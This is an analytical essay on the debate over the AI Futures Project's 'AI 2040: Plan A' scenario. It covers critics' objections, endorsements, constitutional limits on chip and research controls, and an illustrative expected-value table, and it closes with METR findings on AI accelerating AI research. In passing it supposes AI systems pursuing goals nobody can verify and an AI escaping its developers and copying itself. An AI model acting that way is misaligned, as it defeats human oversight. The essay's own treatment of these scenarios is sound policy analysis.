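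*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) disputes that the plan chooses concentrated power. It calls the plan the "polycentric, competitive version of AI governance", with more companies at the frontier and more countries having a say. If that description is right, Plan A is an attempt to escape the dilemma, which Mowshowitz allows for when he says people must pick a poison or find a new one.

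### Do critics owe an alternative?

To those who say that America or China would never agree, Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude", and says that if they are right, they should get to work on an alternative. People close to the plan make a similar demand. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports Kokotajlo's idea that the plan should serve as a floor, so that when a politician makes a proposal on AI, voters can ask whether it would lead to as good an outcome. According to the essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026), the scenario's postscript includes a request that critics compare the plan with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

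An objection can be correct even if the critic has no better plan. If China would reject the deal, for example, the critic's lack of an alternative wouldn't change that. Trying and failing could also be worse than not trying. According to Aventine, Tom Davidson, another critic, argues that the compute overhang would make a failed deal more dangerous than no pause at all.

A critic who says that governments should not attempt Plan A is comparing it with some alternative, and should say what that alternative is and how it would turn out. This takes much less work than writing a 90-page scenario. Mowshowitz himself sometimes accepts less than this. He thanks Bleys Goodson, who wants a less authoritarian route to open research, for offering a modelling tool and admitting to having no plan yet.

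Mowshowitz has no complete plan either. He told The Cognitive Revolution that an easy first step would be an antitrust waiver, so that AI companies could test each other's models and make safety agreements. He would then open the same channels to China and start preparing for verification. To slow things down, he would limit training runs and the compute available to unreleased models, since delaying public releases might not slow development at all. He would advocate a global pause if AI research became largely automated and self-improving, or if a biological or cyber threat arose that nobody could counter by releasing a better model first. These triggers commit him only to changing his own position. In his long post he had doubted that governments would honour triggers agreed in advance, because people had already crossed so many red lines.

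Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes muddling through instead. Mowshowitz calls this "a really dumb strategy" and counts Krier among those who reject the idea of having a plan. That somewhat overstates Krier's position. In the passages that the plan's authors quote in their response, Krier says he is not against preparing. He objects to a big plan fixed in advance, and contrasts it with government strategies that leave plenty of options open. He thinks trial and error remains the best approach to AI except for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, that call for precautions. Krier could probably accept Mowshowitz's fallback argument that people who muddle through should still work out their next options.

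Muddling through is a real alternative, with a good record on earlier technologies. It depends on people noticing their errors, surviving them and having time to correct them. Krier can assume there will be time because he doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap. If Plan A's authors are right about the speed of an unrestrained race, there would be very little time. They reply that Plan A is the most plausible way for muddling through to succeed, because it allows ten years for it instead of a few months.

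A commenter on the LessWrong version of their response found this tendentious, since Plan A also "bakes in" strong policy commitments from the start. Both points are valid. The plan gives researchers far more time for trial and error on alignment, but governments must commit early to a treaty and an inspection system that they can't easily test first. It leaves much else open. In a reply on the thread *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), one of the plan's authors wrote that apart from research transparency and mutually assured compute destruction, the nations of the world "just have to muddle through", case by case.

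## What did supporters value, and does a fictional scenario work as a policy proposal?

The demand that critics offer an alternative comes from Alexander's view of the scenario's purpose. In *Introducing Plan A*, he argues that almost nobody in the debate has described what AI going well would look like. People instead suggest regulating a little more or a little less, or reacting to events as they come, which he thinks can't be done sensibly without a clear goal. Plan A can serve as a floor because it describes one such goal in detail. Voters could use it to judge a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules to compete with China or a retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs.

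He also borrows an argument about timing from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. On this view, a plan that no government would consider in 2026 could still be useful in 2029.

Alexander is not a neutral reviewer, because he wrote parts of the scenario and had recently recommended grants to organisations working on the verification technology it needs. He discloses both facts and says the post is only his own opinion. He also openly calls the plan a wish list and "a crazy thing to try releasing".

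It is reasonable to use the floor to ask any politician where a policy leads, but less fair to measure the answer against the ending of Plan A. Alexander says America "makes only good choices" in the story, and a real retraining programme would have to work despite some bad ones. Plan A asks critics not to compare it with a pleasant fantasy, yet Alexander describes the middle of the scenario as the group's own "pleasant fantasy" about the problems that expert-level AIs would solve. Lifland's estimates are a fairer comparison because, according to Hamamoto, they are medians across good and bad implementations of each plan.

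Using Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals also depends on superintelligence being near. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, pointed out that people who see AI as a normal technology recommend quite different preparations, and asked about the downsides of being wrong. Alexander had written that if AI is a normal technology, none of this really matters. But it would matter to voters who had applied that standard and rejected a sensible jobs programme because it had no answer to superintelligence.

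### What the endorsements praised

Several of the people whose praise Mowshowitz quotes had a connection to the plan. Dean, Lifland and Greenblatt are among its authors. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt is chief scientist. Shlegeris called the scenario the best summary of "the spectrum of possible plans" for preventing an AI catastrophe, which praises the comparison of Plans A to S more than Plan A itself. On LessWrong, someone at Lightcone, which runs the forum, called it a tremendous contribution after working on the project for many months. They said they had seen better plans, but none written up in such detail.

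Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, at first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right" for Plan A to work. He then decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Both reactions could be correct, since the best available plan can still have poor odds. The authors think governments are unlikely to try Plan A, but are much more optimistic about how it would go if governments did. They think most of the luck is needed before the deal begins.

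Mowshowitz responds to the criticism that the scenario is improbable by saying that every real future contains unlikely events, so a story without any would be even less likely. This is true of incidental details, but a plan also depends on certain steps happening. Mowshowitz accepts that a good plan shouldn't rely on too many such steps, and thinks this one has some room to recover from failures. Greenblatt goes further, arguing that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves, and that governments could start with a worse version and improve it. Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, had the same first reaction as Hobbhahn and still wants more nimble plans.

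Andy Masley, an early reviewer of the scenario, gave the most informative endorsement because he kept its reasoning apart from its premises. He listed four assumptions:

- AI progress is extremely rapid.
- Alignment is very difficult at present.
- AI can readily replace human inputs in the economy.
- The world governs the transition well.

He said he had no idea whether any of the four assumptions was true. But granting all four, he was surprised at how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions, and he went on to read a lot about the effect of data centres on the global energy system. His endorsement is evidence that the story is internally consistent, but not that it will happen.

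Boaz Barak of OpenAI didn't agree with everything in Plan A but loved its push for transparency and diffusion. He contrasted this with an idea of safety in which information is restricted and only laboratories, governments and chosen partners get the best models. His support is notable because the plan would require OpenAI to publish its training methods, although he was speaking for himself and not the company.

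Semafor liked the plan's optimism, but most of these supporters admired its thoroughness, usually by comparing it with other proposals. Eli Tyre called it his best current guess at what to do, mainly because so few serious contenders engage with the details. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a full shutdown, said he had never seen a better concrete vision of a positive future, though he doubted the plan would work as written.

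### Policy as fiction

Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law, said he liked AI 2040: Plan A and was glad that people were trying to think about the future in such detail, but he made fun of its format. He marvelled that Bay Area rationalists, the intellectual community around LessWrong, like to communicate policy through "structurally postmodern medium-form fiction writing", and said he wanted to start his next draft bill with a novella set in Victorian London. He still considered the piece a work of fiction and expected the authors to agree.

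The AI Futures Project defends the format with a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which involves trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds and noticing where the writing gets difficult. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. An ordinary policy paper can recommend a verified agreement without saying who inspects what, in which year and with what equipment, but a story has to include those details.

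Writing Plan A as a scenario changed the plan. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree to a halt before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but while drafting they realised that much of the technology for verifying such a halt didn't exist. So they put a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They said this changed their view of what governments should prioritise now.

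This is good evidence that the form helps the people writing the plan, but it is less clear how much it helps readers. A story can show that the parts of a plan fit together and the order they must come in. The story is much weaker evidence that events would unfold that way, because the writers decide how everyone reacts. One LessWrong reviewer, who largely endorsed the advice, placed the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The reviewer expected it to err, as science fiction does, by making the future easier for humans to understand than it will be.

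On the opening page of AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project compares its work to scenario planning by intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners. One of its examples, the International Energy Agency's roadmap to net zero emissions by 2050, is very similar because it also starts from a goal and works out what would have to happen to reach it. Another example, the pandemic exercise Clade X, is less similar because players in such an exercise make their own decisions and can surprise the designers. The AI Futures Project drew on tabletop exercises, but one team wrote every actor's part in the finished scenario.

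### Who is it for?

The day after publication, a commenter called huw asked whether a fictional scenario works as a policy proposal. The question appeared in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Huw wrote that policymakers neither know nor care about acausal trade, the idea that agents who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices. To huw, much of the scenario seemed too "out there" to persuade someone who spends the day on ordinary politics. Toby Tremlett, who had started the thread, guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that it would raise the authors' standing as advisers. Tremlett doubted that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*.

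The group's team page, as Hamamoto quotes it, describes the scenario as a recommendation to American policymakers. Alexander says the group took the question of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text for fear that its strangeness would put off Washington readers, though it still appears in the epilogue and a supplement.

Later events fit Tremlett's guess better than the idea of senators reading 90 pages. The group released a one-page summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He recommended more transparency from the AI industry and a shift of compute away from automating AI research, according to Hamamoto. Neither would require a treaty with China. But *AI 2027* had already made him well known, so Plan A may not be the reason he was invited.

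### Ngo's criticisms and the replies

Richard Ngo's essay *Selective Optimism* is the most searching criticism of the format. Ngo had spent a year as a part-time paid consultant to the AI Futures Project, mostly finding faults in the scenario, and the group asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch. He says the group didn't review the essay, but he warns readers not to treat him as fully unbiased. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists his criticism as constructive. Larsen responded to all of Ngo's criticism, and Mowshowitz reports two of the responses.

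Ngo mainly objects that Plan A is an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. This form is good at showing how the details of a good future could fit together. But readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism. It also leaves out options the authors consider either implausible or undesirable, so readers can't tell why a particular option is missing.

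Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. That helps readers who look it up, but Ngo's complaint was about the scenario itself. Mowshowitz says many people had the same trouble, and thinks any story that follows a single path will cause it. Plan A could still have included more notes like the one saying that the smaller dividends abroad are not what its authors consider fair.

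Ngo also advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because the pace from then on should depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in alignment and what citizens vote for. He worried that, with 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the group wants to hand power to AIs by that year. Mowshowitz replied that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would otherwise have complained first about the lack of them. The group likewise says on its opening page that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. Ngo's worry seems only half right so far, since early press coverage picked up the title but Axios presented 2040 as the end of a delay, not as the date of a handover.

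Ngo's objection to the word "race" is political. He expects AI to cause so much domestic upheaval, well before superintelligence, that leaders in the United States and China will become cautious on their own. He expects the conflict to be between Republicans and Democrats in America, and between the Communist Party and the population in China. He notes that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States was absorbed by civil rights and Vietnam, and it raced hardest only in the space programme. He fears that treating rivalry as the default could help bring it about, and compares this with the mathematician John von Neumann's advocacy of a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He would rather build a treaty on existing domestic regulation, partly because leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to consolidate their power at home.

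Larsen answered that people already think and talk about AI as a race, especially in Washington, and that the scenario has to acknowledge this. Mowshowitz also dislikes the framing, but agreed with Larsen. Larsen's point is a good reason to use the language, but it doesn't answer Ngo's concern that using it makes a race more likely. The authors later moved towards Ngo's view on the order of events. Hamamoto reports that in August they wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into international coordination.

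The scenario goes from a science of alignment in 2038 to the handover in 2040, which Ngo considers far too fast. Even if experts were confident, most people couldn't understand and consent to the change in that time, and he thinks the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there. Mowshowitz says the authors want a slower handover too. If so, the disagreement comes mostly from the format. Alexander commented that the AIs could take until 2100, but he was talking about the step from the handover to superintelligence. The public would still have only a couple of years to get used to the handover itself.

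Ngo has two objections to the speed of progress before that. The first is that hardly anyone wants it. The scenario promises "five centuries in five years", which he thinks even enthusiasts for fast progress would find destabilising. The second is that presenting this speed as the good outcome makes slower futures look politically impossible and lets opponents claim that even safety advocates want rapid change. Larsen's answer to Tabarrok, that the plan recommends scaling quickly to expert-level AI, shows how easily this could happen.

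The other is that he doesn't believe the forecast. He argues that AI's measured abilities have grown much faster than its effects on the world. Someone who saw today's test scores 10 or 20 years ago would have expected AI to have decimated white-collar jobs by now. He offers several possible explanations, including that AI systems rely more on memorisation than people do, and that weak links in the economy hold back the rest. He favours the explanation that many clever minds can fail to produce cumulative progress, as he thinks has happened in psychology. He expects control over AI to become about as important in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military is today. That would be very fast by historical standards, but much slower than the takeoff Plan A is meant to prevent.

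Kokotajlo replied to this point under the essay. He was sympathetic to the rest of it but rejected the charge that *Plan A* accepts a sharp takeoff uncritically. He said his forecasts of AI's effects, which he had published since 2021, had been fairly accurate overall. He had overestimated AI's powers of persuasion but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. He also argued that AI speeding up AI research is a real-world impact, and probably the most important kind. In August the group estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to Hamamoto. This is a strong record for such a bold forecast, but it is weaker evidence about growth of 50% a year, which is far outside anything the forecasts have been tested against so far.

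### An example: China says yes

In the 2029 chapter, the American president proposes cooperation and China accepts. Are the authors recommending that, predicting it or assuming it?

The opening page describes carrying out the plan as a recommendation and the plan's effects as predictions, but this doesn't settle which of the two China's acceptance is. A deal needs both the United States and China, so China's acceptance is part of carrying out the plan. But the group addresses its advice to American policymakers, who can't decide for Beijing.

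Alexander's post gives a clearer rule, which is that the story makes America wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. By this rule, the president's offer is a recommendation that the story assumes someone follows, and China's answer is a prediction. But someone who has read only the opening page wouldn't know this.

How confident the authors are in this prediction is also unclear. Alexander says they find China's agreement plausible, which could mean a chance of 30% or 90%. They give Plan A odds of 3% to 15%, but that figure combines the chance that America makes the offer with the chance that China accepts it. If China would probably refuse, the president needs to prepare for that before making the offer, whereas if China would almost certainly accept, the hard part is getting Washington to make the offer.

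The offer assumes that by 2028, American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement considered this the main political assumption and asked for more on the politics, even if only a list of the assumptions involved. The scenario's website has a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions", but the reader thought the paper hadn't made the political ones explicit. The reader also thought most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, in which case a president worried about AI would have no particular reason to call Beijing.

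The same reader doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies, and said the scenario never considers a government takeover of them. That isn't quite right, because Plan B puts the staff, chips and algorithms of the leading American AI companies into one project under the president's control. Plan A keeps the companies private, which the reader thought was incompatible with a deal with China.

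## Does the expected danger justify the controls the plan would impose?

Under Plan A, governments would inspect data centres, cap the capability of AI and oblige companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project justifies these controls with a forecast on the scenario's opening page that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Several critics rejected the plan because they did not accept this forecast.

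Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lee describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. He thinks both sides hold their view as a deep intuition and can hardly believe the other side is serious. Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and computer security, asked why people hadn't learned from radiology. Some AI researchers predicted in the 2010s that software would soon make radiologists redundant, but hospitals kept hiring them. Mowshowitz disagrees with both Lee and Saxe but likes their directness, and he admits he has found no argument that persuades people like Lee.

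The plan's central worry does not require "near-omnipotence." The danger in the scenario begins when AI does AI research better than people can and nobody can tell whether it shares their goals. The authors do expect much more than that, and in the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of them describes vast numbers of AIs working at 100 or 1,000 times human speed and making discoveries too complicated for any person. Even if Lee is right to doubt that picture, the narrower danger would remain.

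George Hotz, a hacker whose company comma makes driver-assistance hardware, thinks the physical world will slow down an AI takeoff. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he says he believed in a sudden takeoff until he tried to build things. For example, a chip takes three months to make, and people are barely involved, so smarter AI wouldn't speed it up much. Delays like this would slow the scenario's boom in robots and data centres more than they would slow research on better algorithms, which can run on existing chips.

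The most developed alternative is the view of AI as a normal technology, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted a passage in which they argue that a compromise between the two views is unlikely to work. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it worsens AI's ordinary risks by concentrating the market, while spreading open-source AI makes society more resilient to those risks but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls. They make an exception for measures such as transparency, which help in either case. If they are right, much of Plan A would do harm in a world without superintelligence, so governments can't adopt it merely as a precaution.

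### Would slower economic effects change the advice?

Some critics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that the economy will change quickly. The AI deployment worker who raised liability and procurement with Mowshowitz mostly deferred to him on timing, but also mentioned tacit knowledge, or know-how nobody has written down. The commenter argued that AI could overcome these obstacles by itself only if intelligence could solve the problems of trust and legal responsibility, and that better models had so far increased demand for people to install them. AI had also completed only 16% of the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects.

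Krier makes a similar argument about robots. In the passages the plan's authors quote, he says he doesn't expect 50% growth in 2032. He thinks the plan's economic model jumps too quickly from AIs that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of how organisations work.

Shakeel Hashim thinks slower effects from AI would change the plan's advice very little. That is true of its main recommendation, to slow AI development. The danger of losing control depends on what AI can do inside the companies that build it, and those companies don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change their rules. AI could transform AI research while the rest of the economy looked much the same. But the plan's robot quotas and dividend of $1 million a person would make little sense without an economic boom. If the economy changed slowly, voters would also have less reason to demand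 a deal in 2029.

The two sides disagree about the source of their disagreement. One commenter under the authors' response thought that critics usually accept the same raw capabilities but differ over what AI could then do in the world. An author replied that, in his experience, people who talk about real-world bottlenecks turn out to expect much weaker AI. He invited critics to forecast dates for specific milestones. Those forecasts would help because a critic who expected AI to reach all the milestones on time and still predicted little growth would be evidence for the commenter's view.

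### Ramez Naam's charge of authoritarianism

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and clean-energy investor, listed the scenario's main restrictions before judging it. Mowshowitz gives him credit for this but quotes only the verdict, not the list. Naam wrote that the proposals violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He agreed that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but he called the proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said that much of the twentieth century had followed the same pattern. AI 2040: Plan A treats runaway AI as a greater risk than China's oppression of millions of people today, or than the ideologies that killed tens of millions in the last century, and Naam profoundly disagrees. He wants AI safety work to preserve a decentralised, private and free society in which companies and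 governments check one another.

The plan does contain restrictions that bear on both amendments. Scott Alexander lists the rules for chips in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, his answer to this kind of criticism. Other restrictions are covered in the plan authors' response to Krier.

| Restriction in Plan A | Who must comply | Amendment it bears on | Limit or safeguard |
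|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and inspection of chip factories, chip buyers and data centres | Chip makers and companies that use AI chips | Fourth | Covers specialised AI chips, not ordinary phones and laptops |
| Network taps and proof of what code is running | Data centres | Fourth | Consumer AI services keep no record of users' data |
| Compulsory publication of research | AI companies | First | Model weights stay secret |
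| Ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download | AI companies, after 2030 | First | Nobody searches for existing models |
| Bans on dangerous research directions | AI companies and researchers | First | The evidence for each ban is public |
| Tax or quota on consumer chips, if output heads towards twice today's level | Makers and buyers of electronics | Neither directly | Chips redesigned so that they can't train AI are exempt |

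The Fourth Amendment complaint is weak as it applies to private individuals. In the scenario, the search for existing chips covers only companies with at least about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $110 million at the price Alexander gives, and nobody would need a licence for a laptop. American courts already allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing. The network taps raise a harder question because they monitor a company's traffic all the time.

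Naam's First Amendment argument is stronger. Alexander, whose essay is about chips, says little about forcing companies to publish but accepts that the ban on open-weight models is "a genuine cost to freedom". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, write that the Constitution significantly constrains regulation of advanced AI, and that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or model outputs to some degree. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far stricter limits than Plan A, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the obstacle. Their paper deals with licensing models and classifying research as secret. Plan A would instead make companies publish, but its bans on particular kinds of research could face a similar challenge.

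Alexander separates the direct burden of a rule from the abuses that enforcing it can lead to. He compares the plan's chip rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients without creating a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness of regulation. A chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chip makers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and that hardly anyone objected. That precedent is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the rules were part of a decision to sell certain chips to China. People accept conditions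 on exports to a rival more readily than rules for every data centre at home.

Alexander is less confident than Plan A that the controls would not be abused. He worries that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models, which would concentrate power, and never pass the open-research rule that is supposed to spread it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worried about the inspectors, and imagined American immigration agents getting a bigger budget and orders to hunt for illegal data centres. Another replied that inspectors can shut down a data centre and send everyone home, whereas immigration agents can't do their job without detaining people. That is true of a known site, but finding hidden chips would involve informants and raids, and some of the raids would target the wrong people.

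AI 2040: Plan A defends its controls mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse for freedom. On the opening page, the AI Futures Project writes that even if companies made their AIs safe, a tiny group or a single person could end up in control of the world's only superintelligences. Alexander expects that under Plan A, 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries would have roughly equal AIs. This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't answer Naam, who calls superintelligence a made-up threat.

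Mowshowitz adds that governments already violate the spirit of both amendments more seriously and for worse reasons, citing lockdowns, the war on drugs and income tax reporting. He says none of these makes America an authoritarian state. These examples do show that a free country can survive a lot of intrusion. But he would like to abolish much of it himself, and its persistence supports Naam's fear that emergency powers outlast the emergency.

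Naam also said that changing his mind would take evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI that might plausibly want to do harm. He also asked for a believable model of a software-only singularity, in which AI improves explosively through better algorithms without more chips. He considers this improbable because each gain in AI takes much more effort than the one before. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to add research effort faster than the problems got harder.

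Mowshowitz replied that good models of this exist and that Naam rejects them. He said that, in his experience, nobody can satisfy such requests because the goalposts move. He also noted that the takeoff in Plan A uses more chips as well as better software, so disproving the software-only version wouldn't remove the danger. The point about chips is good, but the remark about goalposts is unfair because Naam had named things that people can measure. A measurement available by November bears on Naam's doubt about diminishing returns.

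### Krier's objections

Séb Krier is more concerned about the plan's enforcement tools than about the law. He argues that the state, not commerce, made most of the horrors of the past possible, and that any later government could carry out repression with the network taps and the power to shut down 90% of training compute. He thinks the verification system would detect a country breaking the deal, but not a government abusing its powers under it.

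The authors replied that American presidents already have most of these powers. A president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model's release with export controls, and the public can't see whether the decision was justified. They said the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. A commenter answered that using such powers today takes a lot of political capital and might fail in court. That is a strong reply, because a power a president has to fight for is a weaker threat than one an agency uses every day. One of the authors later granted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a downside for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly.

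Krier also rejects what he calls the "Sand God" view of AI, in which a superintelligence is a single entity with drives of its own. He says he disagrees about how such capabilities would be packaged, not how great they will be, and he prefers researcher Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI. The authors answer that their scenario has many AIs with many different goals, and that describing AIs as having motives helps predict their behaviour. This answers the objection about a single entity, but only partly answers the one about drives. If companies could get the same abilities from systems with no lasting goals, the case for a ten-year delay would be much weaker.

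Plan A describes itself as closer to mandating open source than to banning it, arguing that outsiders can check training code and data more easily than model weights. Krier finds this description misleading because the plan bans open weights. The criticism holds up. One author admitted in the comments that the passage was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would sit in a closed database that only AIs could fully audit.

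Mowshowitz thought Krier was throwing in every standard objection and answered only a few of them. Krier had written that people's reactions to AI policy depend on whether they most fear AIs, companies or governments taking over. Mowshowitz replied that reactions should depend mostly on whether someone expects superintelligence, and observed that people who equate controls on compute with dictatorship rarely expect it. One exception is a commenter under the authors' response, who firmly believes in superintelligence and says this belief is behind some of their doubts about the plan. Someone who expects superintelligence has good reason to want action, but can still fear a government that controls access to it.

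Krier's ninth objection is that people are already working on much of what Plan A recommends, such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz and the authors both reply that this is no argument against the plan. They are right about the measures themselves, but Krier was using the point to show that societies adapt without a state of emergency, and neither reply addresses that.

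### Vitalik Buterin's two worlds

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, posted the analysis that Mowshowitz praised most. RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026) dates it to 11 July. Buterin was struck that the plan and its critics assume completely different worlds. The critics call the plan a threat to freedom and naive about human cooperation, but they don't think it's naive to assume that superintelligence will go well by default, and they don't treat superintelligence itself as a danger to the distribution of power. He thinks their position makes total sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost certain by 2040.

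Buterin would side with the critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology. Confidence that superintelligence was coming in 2030 would move him closer to the plan, which he would still call naive, but less naive than every other option. He has no idea which is right, so he supports work that is worth doing either way, such as secure hardware, formally verified software and defences against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is worth doing but says it wouldn't be enough against superintelligence, and thinks Buterin knows this.

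Buterin also distinguishes between kinds of pause. Some would let a few governments or companies cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. Mutually assured compute destruction would give each of two to five parties the power to shut down computing for everyone, including itself. A government can't favour its friends with that power, which makes it less tempting to abuse. He considers this a big improvement on the usual proposals. It also partly answers Naam, but it covers only the switch that ends the deal, and regulators would still decide from year to year which research to ban.

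He proposes settling the matter with a bargain. Critics and people worried about AI would agree now on a set of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and to be much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them occurred within a set time. Both sides would accept, since critics expect the triggers never to occur and people worried about AI expect that they will. A sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten independently made almost the same offer, to support some international agreement if AI pushed annual growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, or if an AI escaped its developers' control and copied itself.

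Mowshowitz would love such a deal, but he asked who would make it and doubted that the parties would honour it, given how many red lines people had already crossed. Unemployment and growth are also poor triggers, because they measure AI's effects on the economy, which the critics themselves say lag far behind what AI can do. A company could have a superintelligence in its data centre while unemployment was still at 6%.

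### An illustration with invented numbers

Buterin's reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability of early superintelligence, B the plan's benefit if superintelligence comes early, and C the loss the plan causes if it doesn't. The plan is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). The table sets B at 100, and the people in it are fictional.

| Person | p | C | pB | (1 − p)C | Does the plan pay? |
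|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects superintelligence, finds the controls light | 80% | 10 | 80 | 2 | Yes |
| Expects superintelligence, fears the controls | 80% | 200 | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| Undecided on both | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | Break-even |
| Doubts superintelligence, finds the controls light | 10% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Barely |
| Doubts superintelligence, fears the controls | 10% | 200 | 10 | 180 | No |

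If the plan's downside (C) is 10, a 9% chance of early superintelligence (p) is enough to justify the plan, but if C is 200, p must be at least 67%. Lee's doubts lower p, Alexander's essay is meant to show that C is lower, and Naam thinks p is low and C is high. So an argument about drug regulation, which bears on C, doesn't persuade Lee, and an argument about the speed of AI research, which bears on p, wouldn't be enough to persuade Naam.

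B is also uncertain. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors see about a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk halved B to 50, the break-even probability would rise from 9% to 17% for someone who finds the controls light, and from 67% to 80% for someone who fears them.

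C is easy to underestimate because supporters often point out how fast the economy grows in the scenario. That growth depends on expert-level AI, so it would happen only if the forecast is right. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, no boom would offset the plan's drawbacks. On the other hand, as the same sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a limit on capability does little harm if AI never gets near it. The plan would still halt new training runs in 2029, cause the loss of trade secrets, and create an inspection service with powers that someone could abuse.

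The same method gives the value of a trigger. For someone with p at 20% and C at 100, adopting the plan at once has an expected value of 20 − 80, or −60. Suppose a trigger would go off in 90% of the worlds where superintelligence is coming early and in 10% of the others. Adopting the plan only after the trigger would have an expected value of 18 − 8, or +10. If governments honoured the agreement only half the time, the value would be +5. If they always honoured it but the trigger went off so late that B had fallen to 30, the value would be 5.4 − 8, or −2.6. A late trigger can therefore do more harm to the plan's value than unreliable compliance, and a trigger based on unemployment could easily be late.

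Plan A already has something like a trigger, because in the scenario the deal comes only after several alarming incidents convince the US government that AI is getting out of hand. One reader who sees AI as a normal technology was "basically fine" with the plan for this reason.

These sums stop being useful if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, because then any p above zero justifies any controls. Someone who treats permanent tyranny as infinitely bad can use the same argument against the plan.

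### Evidence on timing in late 2026

The strongest evidence for a high p came out in November, four months after the plan. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most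 informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' output has to rise to double the pace of AI progress. An AI's capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers and chips for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

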